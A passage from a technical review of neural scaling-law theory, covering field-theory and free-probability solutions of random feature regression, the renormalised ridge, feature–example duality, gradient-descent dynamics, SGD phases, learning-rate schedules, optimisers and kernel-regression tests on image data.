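The error depends on the weights u only through the features, so Zhang integrates u out. For fixed inputs, the features are Gaussian, and the average of φ_ja φ_jb is the dot product x_a · x_b, which is a kernel. This gives an effective action for inputs and features, in which the kernel matrix replaces the variances. The action also contains a term that prevents the features from influencing the inputs. Zhang handles this term by averaging over the features first, with the inputs fixed, and then over the inputs. According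 to Zhang, this reorganisation makes it possible to go beyond the ridgeless limit.

### Which diagrams matter

To deal with the inverse, expand it in powers of 1/γ:

γQ = 1 − φᵀφ/γ + (φᵀφ)²/γ² − …

Each term is now a product of Gaussian numbers, and the average of such a product is a sum over all ways of pairing the factors. For four of them,

⟨abcd⟩ = ⟨ab⟩⟨cd⟩ + ⟨ac⟩⟨bd⟩ + ⟨ad⟩⟨bc⟩.

A Feynman diagram is a drawing of one such pairing. Every φ carries a feature index and an example index, so one draws it as a double line. The rules for turning a drawing into a number are short:

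- each factor φᵀφ contributes −1/γ;
- each closed feature line contributes N, because the feature index runs over all N features;
- each closed example line contributes D;
- each closed latent line contributes tr Λ^p, where p is the number of input pairings along the line.

The size of a diagram therefore depends on how many closed loops it has. Diagrams that one can draw on a flat sheet without crossing lines have the most loops, and they dominate when N, D and the latent traces are large. For the second-order term, the planar pairings give

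N²D · tr Λ² + N² · (tr Λ)² + ND · (tr Λ)²,

while a typical crossed pairing gives only ND · tr Λ². With 100 features, 100 examples and 1,000 latent directions of variance 1, the planar pairings make up 99.4% of the exact answer.

### Summing the planar diagrams

Infinitely many planar diagrams remain, and for a small ridge, adding them one at a time does not give a useful answer. The same problem arises when 1/(γ + 1) is expanded in powers of 1/γ. At γ = 0.1 the series is 10 − 100 + 1,000 − …, which diverges, although the correct value is 0.909. In a step called resummation, physicists recognise the series as geometric and replace it with 1/(γ + 1), which is valid for every positive γ.

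Let Q̄ and q̄ be the average diagonal entries of Q and q. Every planar diagram for γQ̄ is a chain of blocks strung along an example line, where a block is a piece that does not separate when one cuts this line between its ends. If B is the sum of all possible blocks, then

γQ̄ = 1 + B + B² + … = 1/(1 − B).

B is itself a geometric series. Its simplest block has one feature loop and one latent loop, which gives −(1/γ) · N · tr Λ. The feature loop can carry further diagrams of its own, and including them all replaces N with Nγq̄, so the block becomes −Nq̄ · tr Λ. The next block has one more factor of −1/γ, one more feature loop (Nγq̄), one more example loop (DγQ̄) and one more Λ in its latent loop. The same step leads to every later block. Writing g = γNDq̄Q̄,

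B = −Nq̄ · (tr Λ − g tr Λ² + g² tr Λ³ − …) = −Nq̄ · Σ_k λ_k/(1 + gλ_k).

Substituting B into the first series gives

D(1 − γQ̄) = Σ_k gλ_k/(1 + gλ_k),

and the same argument along a feature line shows that N(1 − γq̄) equals the same sum. Call this sum ρ, and write κ for 1/g. The infinite family of diagrams has become two equations:

ρ = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ),

γ = κ(N − ρ)(D − ρ).

The fraction λ_k/(λ_k + κ) is the share of direction k that the learner captures, as in the ridgeless solution, so ρ is the effective number of directions captured. When γ tends to 0, one of the brackets must vanish. Then ρ equals the smaller of N and D, and κ equals Δ_n/n, where n is that smaller number. (A solution with κ = 0 also exists on paper, but it makes q̄ negative, which is impossible for a positive ridge.)

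### The loss at any ridge

The squared error contains two resolvents, so its diagrams have an upper and a lower row, with some pairings running between them. Zhang shows that their sum splits into a product. One factor collects a small set of primary diagrams, and the other accounts for repeated pairings between the rows. Both again come from geometric series. In terms of κ and ρ, the result is

L = (σ²/2) · κND / [ (N − ρ) + (D − ρ) + (N − ρ)(D − ρ)/(ρ − ρ₂) ],

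with ρ₂ = Σ_k λ_k²/(λ_k + κ)². This holds for any spectrum, provided the sizes are large and M is the largest of them. If γ tends to 0 with N < D, then ρ = N, only D − N survives in the square bracket, and the formula reduces to the ridgeless one.

For power-law data with λ_1 = 1, replacing the sums with integrals gives κ = (I/ρ)^(1+α) and ρ₂ = αρ/(1+α), where I is the same integral as before. The loss then depends on the ridge only through ρ. For α = 1, leaving out the prefactor σ²/2, it is

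2.47 / [ 2ρ − (1/N + 1/D)ρ² ].

The loss is lowest when 1/ρ = 1/N + 1/D, where it equals 2.47 · (1/N + 1/D). The best learner therefore captures fewer effective directions than it has features or examples. With D = 400:

| Features N | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without a ridge | 0.0329 | 0.0247 | infinite | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |
| Loss at the best ridge | 0.0308 | 0.0185 | 0.0123 | 0.0093 | 0.0077 |
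| Directions ρ at the best ridge | 80 | 133 | 200 | 267 | 320 |

The ridge lowers the loss by only 6% at N = 100. At N = 400 it removes the double-descent peak, and 400 features with the best ridge do as well as 800 without one.

Zhang's curves also show that too large a ridge always raises the loss, while too small a ridge matters mainly near N = D. At N = 100, dividing the optimal ridge by 100 raises the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0328, while multiplying it by 100 raises the loss to about 0.078. At N = 400, either change triples the loss.

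### Scaling laws for the best ridge

For other values of α, the lowest loss is

L ≈ (σ²/2) · I^(1+α) · F · (1/N + 1/D)^α,

with the correction factor

F = ((1+ν)/2)^(1+α) · (2+α)/(1 + (1+α)ν),

ν² = 1 − 4ωND/(N+D)², ω = (α−1)(α+2)/(α(α+1)).

F is exactly 1 when α = 1, and it approaches 1 when either N or D is much larger than the other. At N = D it is 1.10 for α = 0.3 and 0.72 for α = 2. The formula that Maloney and colleagues fitted was therefore a good approximation but not exact. For a given α, F depends only on the ratio N/D, so when N and D grow in proportion, it changes the level of the loss but not the exponent.

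These formulas are least reliable for small α, because their integrals include directions beyond the M-th, while the model has only M. With α = 0.3, M = 6,000, N = 400 and unlimited data, these extra directions account for more than a quarter of the predicted loss. This error matters for language models because their exponents are small. The two equations for κ and ρ avoid it because they keep the sum over the actual M directions.

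The best ridge has a scaling law of its own:

γ* ≈ I^(1+α) · (2/(α(1+α))) · ((1+ν)/2)^(α−1) · (1/N + 1/D)^(α−1).

For α = 1, the best ridge γ* is 2.47 regardless of N and D. If N and D both grow tenfold, γ* grows about fivefold for α = 0.3 and shrinks tenfold for α = 2. Since γ is weighed against an error summed over all examples, the ridge per example is γ*/D, which falls as D^(−α) when N/D is fixed.

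So the best ridge per example and the loss should fall with the same exponent, which is a grade 2 prediction. If it holds, one could save work by tuning the penalty on small models and extrapolating. Zhang proposes measuring this scaling in practical models but does not do so in the paper.

### Exchanging features and examples

Each entry of the feature matrix is φ_ja = u_j1x_1a + … + u_jMx_Ma, where feature j contributes M random weights and example a contributes M random latent values. One could transpose the matrix and treat the examples as features and the features as examples. The latent values have unequal variances and the weights have equal ones, but this difference has no effect because the training features and examples enter the diagrams only through the product of the input and weight variances.

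In the diagrams, the exchange turns feature lines into example lines and vice versa. Zhang calls it a duality and shows that every planar diagram in the loss either maps to itself or swaps places with another. The least obvious step concerns two kinds of sub-diagram, with n_c copies of one and n_v copies of the other, that turn into each other. If a diagram also contains n_d pairs of a self-dual piece, the number of ways to assemble it is

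C(n_c + n_d, n_d) · C(n_v + n_d, n_d),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Swapping n_c and n_v leaves this number unchanged, so the total is unchanged too.

It follows that L(N, D) = L(D, N) for every value of the ridge parameter. For example, a learner with 100 features and 400 examples has the same average loss as one with 400 features and 100 examples. The loss curve for growing N with unlimited data is therefore the same as the curve for growing D with unlimited features, so α_N = α_D. The spectrum still determines the value of this shared exponent.

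Noise in the targets breaks the duality because it belongs to the examples and has no counterpart among the features. In the ridgeless limit, noise of variance s² adds

(s²/2) · N/(D − N) when N < D,

(s²/2) · [ D/(N − D) + α ] when N > D.

With α = 1, the noise adds one third of s²/2 for 100 features and 400 examples, but four thirds of s²/2 for 400 features and 100 examples. The extra α does not shrink as D grows, as long as N stays well above D, because a ridgeless learner with more features than examples fits the noise exactly. If the irreducible loss of language models acts like target noise, we should not expect an exact symmetry between N and D.

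The duality also relies on averaging over teachers whose weights have equal typical size. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, allow a fixed target with exponent β. In the ridgeless case without noise, their results become

α_N = min(β, 1 + α), α_D = min(β, 2 + 2α).

The exponents are equal when β is at most 1 + α, and they differ when the target is concentrated more strongly in the leading directions. For α = 0.3 and β = 2, α_N is 1.3 and α_D is 2. This difference cannot explain the gap between Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, because the model's two exponents can differ only if both exceed 1.

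In the same regime, a shortage of features can limit the loss even when features far outnumber examples. The randomness of the features adds an error of about D^(−α)/N, which becomes larger than the main error D^(−β) once D exceeds roughly N^(1/(β−α)). With 10,000 features, α = 0.3 and β = 2, this happens at only a couple of hundred examples. Averaging the predictions of learners with different random features removes the extra error.

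Zhang expects the duality to fail in networks that learn their features, because those features depend on the examples. This could explain why the exponents of real networks are close but not equal, though the model can't be used to test this explanation.

The duality is related to a research programme that builds field theories out of neural networks. A network with randomly drawn parameters computes a random function, much like a fluctuating field. One can calculate averages such as ⟨f(x_1)f(x_2)⟩ by integrating over the parameters, or over functions weighted by e^(−S) for some action S. The programme's goal is to find a network and a parameter distribution that reproduce a chosen action, which is hard in general. In a linear model each parameter corresponds to one feature, while the couplings in an action over functions are labelled by inputs, so switching between the two descriptions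 resembles exchanging features and examples. Zhang offers the solved model as an example to learn from. The connection has not yet produced a prediction about scaling laws.

### Other routes to the same formulas

Field theory is one of several ways to average over the disorder. In the replica method, theorists imagine n copies of the learner that share the same data, calculate the average for whole numbers n, and then let n tend to 0. The last step is hard to justify in general, but it gives the right answer for these regressions. In the cavity method, they calculate how the solution changes when they add a single example or feature.

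Free probability studies large random matrices whose principal directions are randomly rotated relative to one another. Its central formulas sum over groupings that do not cross, which Maloney and colleagues point out is equivalent to the planar rule. Atanasov and colleagues use its S-transform. For two such matrices, the S-transform of the product is the product of the S-transforms, just as the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. This suits regression because the covariance measured on D examples is the true covariance multiplied by a random noise matrix. A few lines of algebra reproduce earlier results from the replica and cavity methods and the ridgeless formulas of Maloney and colleagues.

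### The renormalised ridge

The central quantity in this approach is κ. Suppose first that the learner uses the latent directions themselves as features. After averaging over training sets, one can replace the noisy measured covariance with the true one, provided one also replaces the ridge per example, γ/D, with a larger value:

κ = (γ/D) / (1 − ρ/D) = γ/(D − ρ).

Atanasov and colleagues call κ the renormalised ridge. On average, a learner with D examples and ridge γ makes the same predictions as one with unlimited data and ridge κ. With N random features of unit weight variance, the kernel is on average N times as large, which divides the effective ridge by N. The randomness of the features also adds noise, which raises the ridge by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ/N). Together, these steps give Zhang's second equation, γ = κ(N − ρ)(D − ρ).

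The renormalised ridge κ can be positive even when the actual ridge is zero. With α = 1, D = 400 and unlimited features, κ is about equal to the variance of the 255th direction, so the learner captures less than half of each direction after that.

One can estimate κ without knowing the true spectrum, because ρ can be computed from the training inputs, their features and the ridge. The expected test error, including any noise in the test targets, is the training error divided by (1 − ρ/D)². At the best ridge for N = D = 400 in the table above, ρ is 200, so the training error should be a quarter of the test error. Atanasov and colleagues cite work by Wei and coworkers in which this estimate accurately predicted scaling laws for regression with the tangent kernel of a pretrained network.

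The renormalised ridge also helps explain double descent. In ridgeless regression on M directions of equal variance 1, with noisy targets, κ is 0 when there are more examples than directions (D > M) and M/D − 1 when there are fewer. If M is twice D, κ is 1 and the learner captures half of each direction. κ acts as an implicit penalty that limits the size of the weights, even though the learner fits every example exactly. Near D = M, this penalty is close to zero and there are barely enough examples to determine the weights, so a little noise produces very large weights.

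The peak is a matter of variance, meaning that the fitted function swings widely from one random draw to another. In the model of Maloney and colleagues with α = 1 and N just below D = 400, a single ridgeless learner has an enormous expected loss. The average prediction of very many such learners, each with its own features and examples, would have a loss of about 0.0031. (Together they would use far more data, so this is not a free improvement.)

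The test error can peak even without noise in the targets, because directions that the learner cannot yet resolve act as noise. Atanasov and colleagues show this with a spectrum made of steps, containing 10 directions of variance 1, 100 of variance 0.01 and 10,000 of variance 0.00001. The test error can rise again as the number of examples approaches the number of directions in a step. A power-law spectrum has no steps, so with unlimited features, random sampling multiplies the error by a constant, 1 + α in the ridgeless case, and there is no peak. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the peak arises only because N and D are both finite and nearly equal.

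Atanasov and colleagues describe the change from γ to κ as an exact example of renormalisation. It is one in an established sense, because κ absorbs the fluctuations of a finite sample, just as a particle's measured mass in field theory includes the effect of fluctuations and so differs from the mass in the equations. But they solve an equation for κ only once. The calculation is not a renormalisation-group flow, since it has no repeated coarse-graining and rescaling and no fixed point.

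The exponents are not universal, because the loss exponent depends on α. The theory does have a weaker kind of universality. Under suitable conditions, when N and D are large, non-Gaussian data give the same error as Gaussian data with the same covariance, though the error still depends on the spectrum.

### What field theory adds

The field-theory method mainly adds precision. Zhang used it to replace a fitted formula with a derived one, find the size of its error, and obtain the scaling of the best ridge, which the ridgeless solution could not provide. The diagrams also show where the symmetry between N and D comes from and what breaks it. In principle, crossed diagrams can extend the method by supplying corrections for finite N and D, although Atanasov and colleagues find excellent agreement with simulations from the leading term alone.

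The field-theory solution relies on the same mechanism as before, in which the loss follows a power law because the spectrum does. Free probability leads to the same equations without an action. Zhang suggests that the model may serve as an "Ising model" for neural scaling laws, after the simple model of a magnet made of up and down spins. The comparison is fair for solvability but otherwise too favorable, because the exponent in the random feature model is an input. The Ising model's exponents follow from the model itself and also describe real fluids near their critical points.

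Zhang regards models that learn their own features as the essential next step. One candidate is a quadratic model, whose output depends on products of pairs of parameters as well as on single parameters. Zhang expects the duality to fail in such models but hopes it will still limit the difference between α_N and α_D.

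## Models that follow training step by step and predict how to spend compute

The formulas of Maloney and colleagues and of Zhang describe a regression solved exactly. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, approaches that solution in many small steps, and each step uses compute. The formulas don't include the number of steps, so they can't show how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and longer training.

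The earlier rule N = D assumes that one pass through the data is enough to reach the solution. This is far from true for gradient descent when the spectrum is steep. With α = 1, learning the thousandth direction takes about a million times as many steps as learning the first.

### How long each direction takes

At each step, gradient descent changes every weight by the slope of the loss times a small number η, the learning rate. In a linear model with unlimited data, the slope along principal direction k is λ_k times the remaining error in that weight. Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ_k, and after t steps the fraction left is

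(1 − ηλ_k)^t ≈ e^(−ηλ_k t).

Learning direction k takes about 1/(ηλ_k) steps, which grows as k^(1+α). Raising the learning rate η cannot offset this, because the error in the first direction grows once η exceeds 2/λ_1.

After t steps, the learner has picked up roughly the first k* ∝ t^(1/(1+α)) directions. The loss is the target's weight on the rest:

L(t) ≈ Σ k^−(1+β) over k > k* ∝ k*^(−β) ∝ t^(−β/(1+α)).

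A model with N features can learn at most about N directions, however long it trains, so its loss levels off near N^(−β). The size exponent β is 1 + α times the time exponent, because each added feature lets the model learn about one more direction, while each further direction takes more training steps than the last.

Suppose each step uses one new example, so that compute is C = N × t, leaving out constant factors. The two limits are equal when t = N^(1+α), which means that training should stop at about the time the model learns its N-th direction. Then C = N^(2+α), and

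N ∝ C^(1/(2+α)), t ∝ C^((1+α)/(2+α)), L ∝ C^(−β/(2+α)).

The target exponent β affects how fast the loss falls but not how to split the budget. For α = β = 1, here are three ways to spend a budget of C = 1,000,000, for a learner that uses the top N directions with ηλ_1 = 1:

| Features N | Steps t | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

The smallest model's loss is limited by its number of features, and the largest model's by its number of training steps. With a thousand times the compute, the best model has 1,000 features and reaches a loss of about 0.001 after a million steps. The best number of features, N, is then ten times larger and the loss ten times smaller, so both scaling exponents are one third.

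Under Chinchilla's rule, N grows as C^(1/2), so the optimal use of ten times the compute is about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. In the linear model with α = 1, it is 2.2 times the features and 4.6 times the steps. A smaller α narrows the gap. In one-pass training with a fixed number of examples per step, tokens are proportional to steps, so Hoffmann's α_D corresponds to the time exponent and the model predicts α_N/α_D = 1 + α. Hoffmann's values of α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28 then imply α = 0.21 and N ∝ C^0.45.

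This match doesn't test the model, since α was chosen to produce it. The order of the exponents is a better test, because no positive α can make α_D larger than α_N. Hoffmann's values are consistent with that constraint, but the later replication's estimates of about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data have the opposite order. The difference is too small for either set of values to be decisive.

### Finite data and finite width together

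Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solve the dynamics of a random feature model with N features and D training examples. The remaining errors in all the latent directions form a vector v that obeys

dv/dt = −(AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/D) v,

where A contains the random feature weights and Ψ the training inputs. On average, the first bracket is 1 and the second is the diagonal table of variances λ_k. If we used these averages, every direction would decay separately, as above. For finite N and D, the random parts of the brackets couple the directions to one another.

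Dynamical mean-field theory handles the coupling by letting each direction respond to the average effect of all the others, including a memory of earlier times. It is easiest to solve at a single frequency ω, where the response of direction k is

H_k = 1/(iω + λ_k R_1R_3), with R_1 = 1 − ρ/D and R_3 = 1 − ρ/N.

Here ρ is the same sum over directions as in the ridge solution, with κ = iω/(R_1R_3), and both are now complex numbers. Rearranging gives

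iωND = κ(N − ρ)(D − ρ),

which is Zhang's equation with iωND in place of the ridge γ. Stopping early thus acts rather like a ridge penalty. Late training corresponds to low frequencies, and as ω tends to 0 the theory returns to the ridgeless solution.

For typical power-law data, the loss falls as t^(−β/(1+α)) until it plateaus at N^(−β) or D^(−β). Early in training, the gap between a finite model and an infinite one shrinks as 1/N, which is the variance-limited scaling of Bahri and colleagues. Simulations with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5 followed all these laws.

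The theory also describes overfitting. On the first pass through the training examples, they act like fresh data, and training and test loss differ only by an amount of order 1/D. Repeated passes let the model fit quirks of the sample, and the gap gradually widens. In a simulation with D = 128, the training loss of models with more features than examples eventually fell exponentially towards zero, while their test loss levelled off. Adding features made training faster but could not lower this plateau indefinitely. With more data, overfitting began later, and with fresh examples at every step this plateau does not occur.

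Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, use field-theory methods to derive a related theory that adds a ridge penalty and random noise in the updates. The model's test error falls to a minimum and then rises, because the average error in each direction shrinks with time while the fluctuations around it grow. The best time to stop training is when the growth begins to outweigh the shrinkage. They checked this against simulations of the model.

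Bordelon and colleagues also tested their theory on a real architecture, the ResNet family of image networks. The task was to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a set of several million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. The tangent kernel's spectrum fell as k^(−2.0), so α = 1, and the part of the task outside the first k directions fell as k^(−0.15), so β = 0.15. The predicted compute exponent is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and networks restricted to their linear approximation matched it closely.

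This is a grade 3 success, but only for linearised networks. At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Ordinary ResNets, whose features could change, improved considerably faster.

### The phase plane

Real training estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the sampling adds noise. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, study SGD on the random feature model with fresh examples, a constant learning rate and no noise in the targets. The expected loss obeys

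L(t) = F(t) + K(t−1)L(0) + K(t−2)L(1) + … + K(0)L(t−1).

F(t) is essentially the loss without SGD noise, and K(s) is the share of one unit of noise that survives s further steps. Each step injects noise in proportion to the current loss, since larger errors cause larger updates. For α > 0, and leaving out constant factors, the solution has four terms:

- training time, t^(−β/(1+α));
- model size, N^(−min(β, 1+α));
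- distortion, N^(−1) · t^(−α/(1+α)), which appears only when β > 1 + α;
- SGD noise, t^(−(1+2α)/(1+α)).

Distortion arises because random features spread a little of each leading direction over many others that take much longer to learn. The best N for a given budget lies where two of the terms are equal, and which two depends on α and β. Paquette and colleagues therefore divide the plane of the two exponents into four phases, with three further subdivisions. These are the main ones in the present notation:

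| Phase | Region | Terms that balance | Best N | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | α > 0, β < 1+α | time and size | C^(1/(2+α)) | C^(−β/(2+α)) |
| II | α > 0, 1+α < β < 1+2α | time and distortion | C^((β−α)/(1+β)) | C^(−β/(1+β)) |
| III | α > 0, β > 1+2α | SGD noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1+2α)/(2+2α)) |
| Ib | α < 0, 0 < β < 1+α | time and size | C^(1/2) | C^(−β/2) |
| IVa | −0.41 < α < 0, β > 1+α | SGD noise and size | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1+α)/2) |

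The remaining two, Ic and IVb, cover flatter spectra with β > 1 + α, and their best N depends on both exponents. The worked example with α = β = 1 is in Phase Ia. Its SGD noise falls as t^(−3/2), much faster than the main error, which falls as t^(−1/2), so the simple balance was correct.

In three phases, the compute-optimal model size grows as the square root of compute, as in Chinchilla. In Phase III, setting the noise term equal to the distortion term gives t = N for any exponents. In Phase Ib, the total variance of the inputs grows without limit as latent directions are added, and SGD stays stable only if the learning rate shrinks as N^α. The N-th direction then takes about N steps to learn, so again t ∝ N.

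Paquette and colleagues see the one-half split as a possible universal law and as theoretical support for Chinchilla. The loss exponents make this hard to accept for most of the region. Hoffmann's formula implies that the reducible loss falls as about C^(−0.15), but the exponent is always above 0.5 in Phase III and above 0.29 in Phase IVa. Phase Ib can produce 0.15, with β = 0.3, but only if the spectrum falls more slowly than 1/k. Phase Ia with a small positive α also gives a split close to one half and seems the more natural candidate.

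The evidence for the phases comes from mathematics and simulation, not from trained networks. On the border between Phases II and III, with between 200 and 12,800 features, the measured loss exponent was 0.648 against a predicted 0.643. The best N grew with an exponent of 0.508 or 0.525, depending on the estimation method, against a predicted 0.5. Elsewhere convergence was slow, and near some phase boundaries the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes that could be simulated in a day on one A100 processor. A straight line fitted to real training runs could likewise give an exponent that has not yet converged.

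### Learning-rate schedules

A constant learning rate works badly when the targets themselves are noisy. If it is large, noise keeps shaking the weights, and if it is small, the slow directions never get learned. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, give the excess loss after T steps as

(ηT)^(−β/(1+α)) + η · (noise variance/batch size).

Balancing the terms shows that the best constant learning rate and the resulting loss both fall as T^(−β/(1+α+β)). For α = β = 1, the loss falls as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/2) without noise.

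Bordelon and Mori then use control theory to find the best of all possible schedules. This schedule improves the exponent to β/(1 + max(α, β)), which returns the exponent in the worked example to one half. Its shape depends on the task. In the easy phase, where β > α, the learning rate starts lower for longer runs and decays throughout as (1 − t/T)^(1+2α). In the hard phase, where β < α, it stays at the highest stable value for most of the run and then falls quickly over a share of the steps that shrinks as T grows. This resembles the warmup-stable-decay schedule that many language-model developers use, but without the warmup. In simulations with β = 2.5, the best schedule raised the exponent from 0.56 to 0.71 for α = 1, and from 0.33 to 0.50 for α = 4.

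The theory predicts that, with a decaying schedule, the best starting learning rate is independent of the length of the run in the hard phase and falls as runs get longer in the easy phase. Bordelon and Mori found that the best rate did not depend on run length in ResNets trained with SGD on CIFAR-5M. This fits the earlier kernel measurement of α = 1 and β = 0.15, which puts that task in the hard phase. In transformers with 125 million parameters trained on web text, they found that the best rate fell with run length. The language result is weaker evidence, because those runs used the Adam optimiser, which the theory does not cover, and there was no measured spectrum from which to predict the phase.

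The schedule result also implies that α_D can be at most α_N/(1 + α_N) if β = α_N and the targets are noisy. For Hoffmann's α_N of 0.34, this limit is 0.25, slightly below the reported α_D of 0.28 and well below the replication's 0.37. Either the noise in text does not act like noise in a regression target, or language models learn from data more efficiently than SGD on fixed features.

### Optimisers

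Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. Theorists often replace Adam with the simpler signSGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, derive signSGD's compute-optimal exponents in the random feature model. With a constant learning rate, signSGD matches SGD in Phases Ia and II and beats it in most of Phases III and IV, where SGD noise is the bottleneck. For α = 1 and β = 3.5, the exponent is 0.78 for signSGD and 0.75 for SGD. A warmup-stable-decay schedule also improves signSGD's exponent in part of Phase Ia. For α = β = 1, their bound gives an exponent of at least 6/17, or about 0.35, compared with 1/3 for SGD. They expect Adam to follow the same laws, and it did in their simulations.

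A much larger gain is possible if each parameter corresponds to one principal direction, a case that *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses with noisy targets. The slope along direction k is λ_k times the remaining error, and its noise is typically of size √λ_k. When noise dominates, the average sign is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so direction k learns at a rate proportional to √λ_k instead of λ_k. The square root flattens the spectrum, so directions with small λ_k learn faster relative to the others.

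With the best schedule, SGD's data exponent is the smaller of β/(1+α) and β/(1+β), while signSGD's is the smaller of 2β/(1+α) and β/(1+β). With the ResNet values of α = 1 and β = 0.15, switching from SGD to signSGD would raise the exponent from 0.075 to 0.13. Halving the excess loss would then take about 200 times as much data, instead of about 10,000 times as much. When β > α, the two methods have the same exponent, but signSGD can use larger batches and so needs fewer sequential steps.

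The advantage depends on how the parameters line up with the data. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, it faded when they rotated the features so that each parameter mixed several directions, or when the noise no longer followed the spectrum. Random features mix all the directions, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues found only modest gains.

Wang and colleagues also trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. They fitted their formula to loss curves from two learning-rate schedules and predicted the curve for a third. They also predicted the curve for a batch size of 256 from those for 64 and 128. The predictions were accurate for both signSGD and Adam. However, the formula has seven fitted constants, including the exponents, so the experiment supports the formula's form but not the square-root law.

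Momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier steps to the current one, can also change exponents. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that momentum does so in the random feature model if its strength increases with model size. The paper's numerical solutions suggest that Adam with the common cosine schedule scales no better than SGD. According to *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026), two standard kinds of momentum leave the data exponent unchanged for small batches but improve on SGD for larger ones.

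Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, report a larger effect. In simulated random feature regression with α = 1, they measured a size exponent of 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for natural gradient, a method that learns all directions at the same speed. But they ran gradient descent for only 2,000 steps and computed the natural-gradient solution exactly. At α = 1, gradient descent can learn only a few dozen directions in 2,000 steps, so the larger models were limited by training time rather than by their number of features. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference in training time. Ramani and Jain themselves cite evidence that the speed advantage of two newer optimisers, Muon and SOAP, over a version of Adam shrinks from about 1.4 times in small language models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, whereas a better exponent would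 have made it grow.

### Loss curves that collapse

The balance between size and time has a consequence for the whole training run. In Hoffmann's formula, with t counted in tokens and constants absorbed into the units, the reducible loss is t^(−α_D) + N^(−α_N), and the best split satisfies α_D · t^(−α_D) = α_N · N^(−α_N). Dividing the loss at a fraction x of the run by the final loss gives

ℓ(x) = (r · x^(−α_D) + 1)/(r + 1), with r = α_N/α_D.

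N cancels, so models of every size should follow the same curve. In the worked example, r = 2 and α_D = 1/2, so the loss halfway through training is 28% above its final value for a model of any size. If training length grows with N at any other rate, N does not cancel and the curves separate.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, observed this collapse in real networks. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on CIFAR-5M images and on chess games, and simpler networks on an artificial regression task. After they subtracted an estimated irreducible loss, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, these curves matched each other more closely than curves from repeated runs of a single model with different random seeds. They call this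 supercollapse, and in some cases it lasted for the final half of training.

The curves lie close together because each is divided by its own run's final loss. If noise makes a run's loss slightly low late in training, its final loss is usually low too, so the division cancels this shared deviation. A small learning rate also adds little new noise before the run ends. This account predicts that the spread between curves is proportional to √(η(1 − τ)), where η is the learning rate and τ is the fraction of the learning rate, summed over the whole run, that has already been applied. The measured spread followed this rule under many learning-rate schedules.

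Decaying learning-rate schedules also bend the loss curves away from power laws, yet the curves still collapse. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple noise model, in which lowering the learning rate reduces the loss in proportion to the gradient noise. With one fitted constant, 0.21, the noise model used constant-rate curves to predict losses well for other schedules, model sizes and training lengths. However, it requires measuring the gradient noise in the same run whose loss it predicts.

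The curves for different model sizes collapse onto one, but each task and schedule has its own curve. The collapse is also sensitive to mistakes in how training settings are scaled with model size. For chess, the best number of training tokens grew as N^1.02, and raising the exponent to 1.2 visibly separated the curves while making the final losses only slightly worse. In the artificial task, using the same learning rate at all widths, instead of adjusting it by a standard rule, also broke the collapse, even among small networks with almost identical final losses.

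These experiments confirm on trained networks that the loss is close to a sum of two power laws and that compute-optimal training balances them. They take the exponents from the data, so they don't test where the exponents come from. In the linear model, the exponent of 1.02 for chess would equal 1 + α, which implies a spectrum falling almost exactly as 1/k. Measuring the kernel's spectrum directly on chess games could check that.

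## Testing the spectral theories on real data and real networks

To test the spectral theories, researchers choose a kernel, compute it for every pair of examples in a dataset, and find the principal directions of the resulting table. The variances along these directions give the spectrum exponent α, and the components of the labels along them give the target exponent β. For ridgeless regression without noise, the theory predicts α_D = min(β, 2 + 2α). Researchers then train the learner on increasingly large samples and compare the measured slope with the prediction.

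The prediction uses the task's labels but no loss curve, so agreement counts as a grade 3 success.

### Kernel regression on images

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, ran this test by using regression to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and one group of five object classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. The exponents predicted from the labels' weights were 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, and the measured exponents were about 0.4 and 0.1. The difference hardly matters for MNIST, but halving the error on CIFAR-10 takes about 1,000 times as much data at the measured exponent and about 20,000 times as much at the predicted one.

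The Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave the same exponents. Spigler and colleagues can explain this when the data lie on a regular grid. In that case, the principal directions of both kernels are waves, and D examples resolve the waves that are longer than the grid spacing. The loss is the target's weight on the finer waves, for any kernel that does not give too much weight to fine detail. Real images do not lie on a grid, and Spigler and colleagues do not explain why the exponents also agree on them.

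The grid calculation also shows why the number of pixels is the wrong measure of dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, an exponent of 0.1 would require a target with about 150 continuous derivatives. But as the dataset grows, the distances between neighbouring CIFAR-10 images shrink as they would in about 35 dimensions, where fewer than two derivatives are enough.

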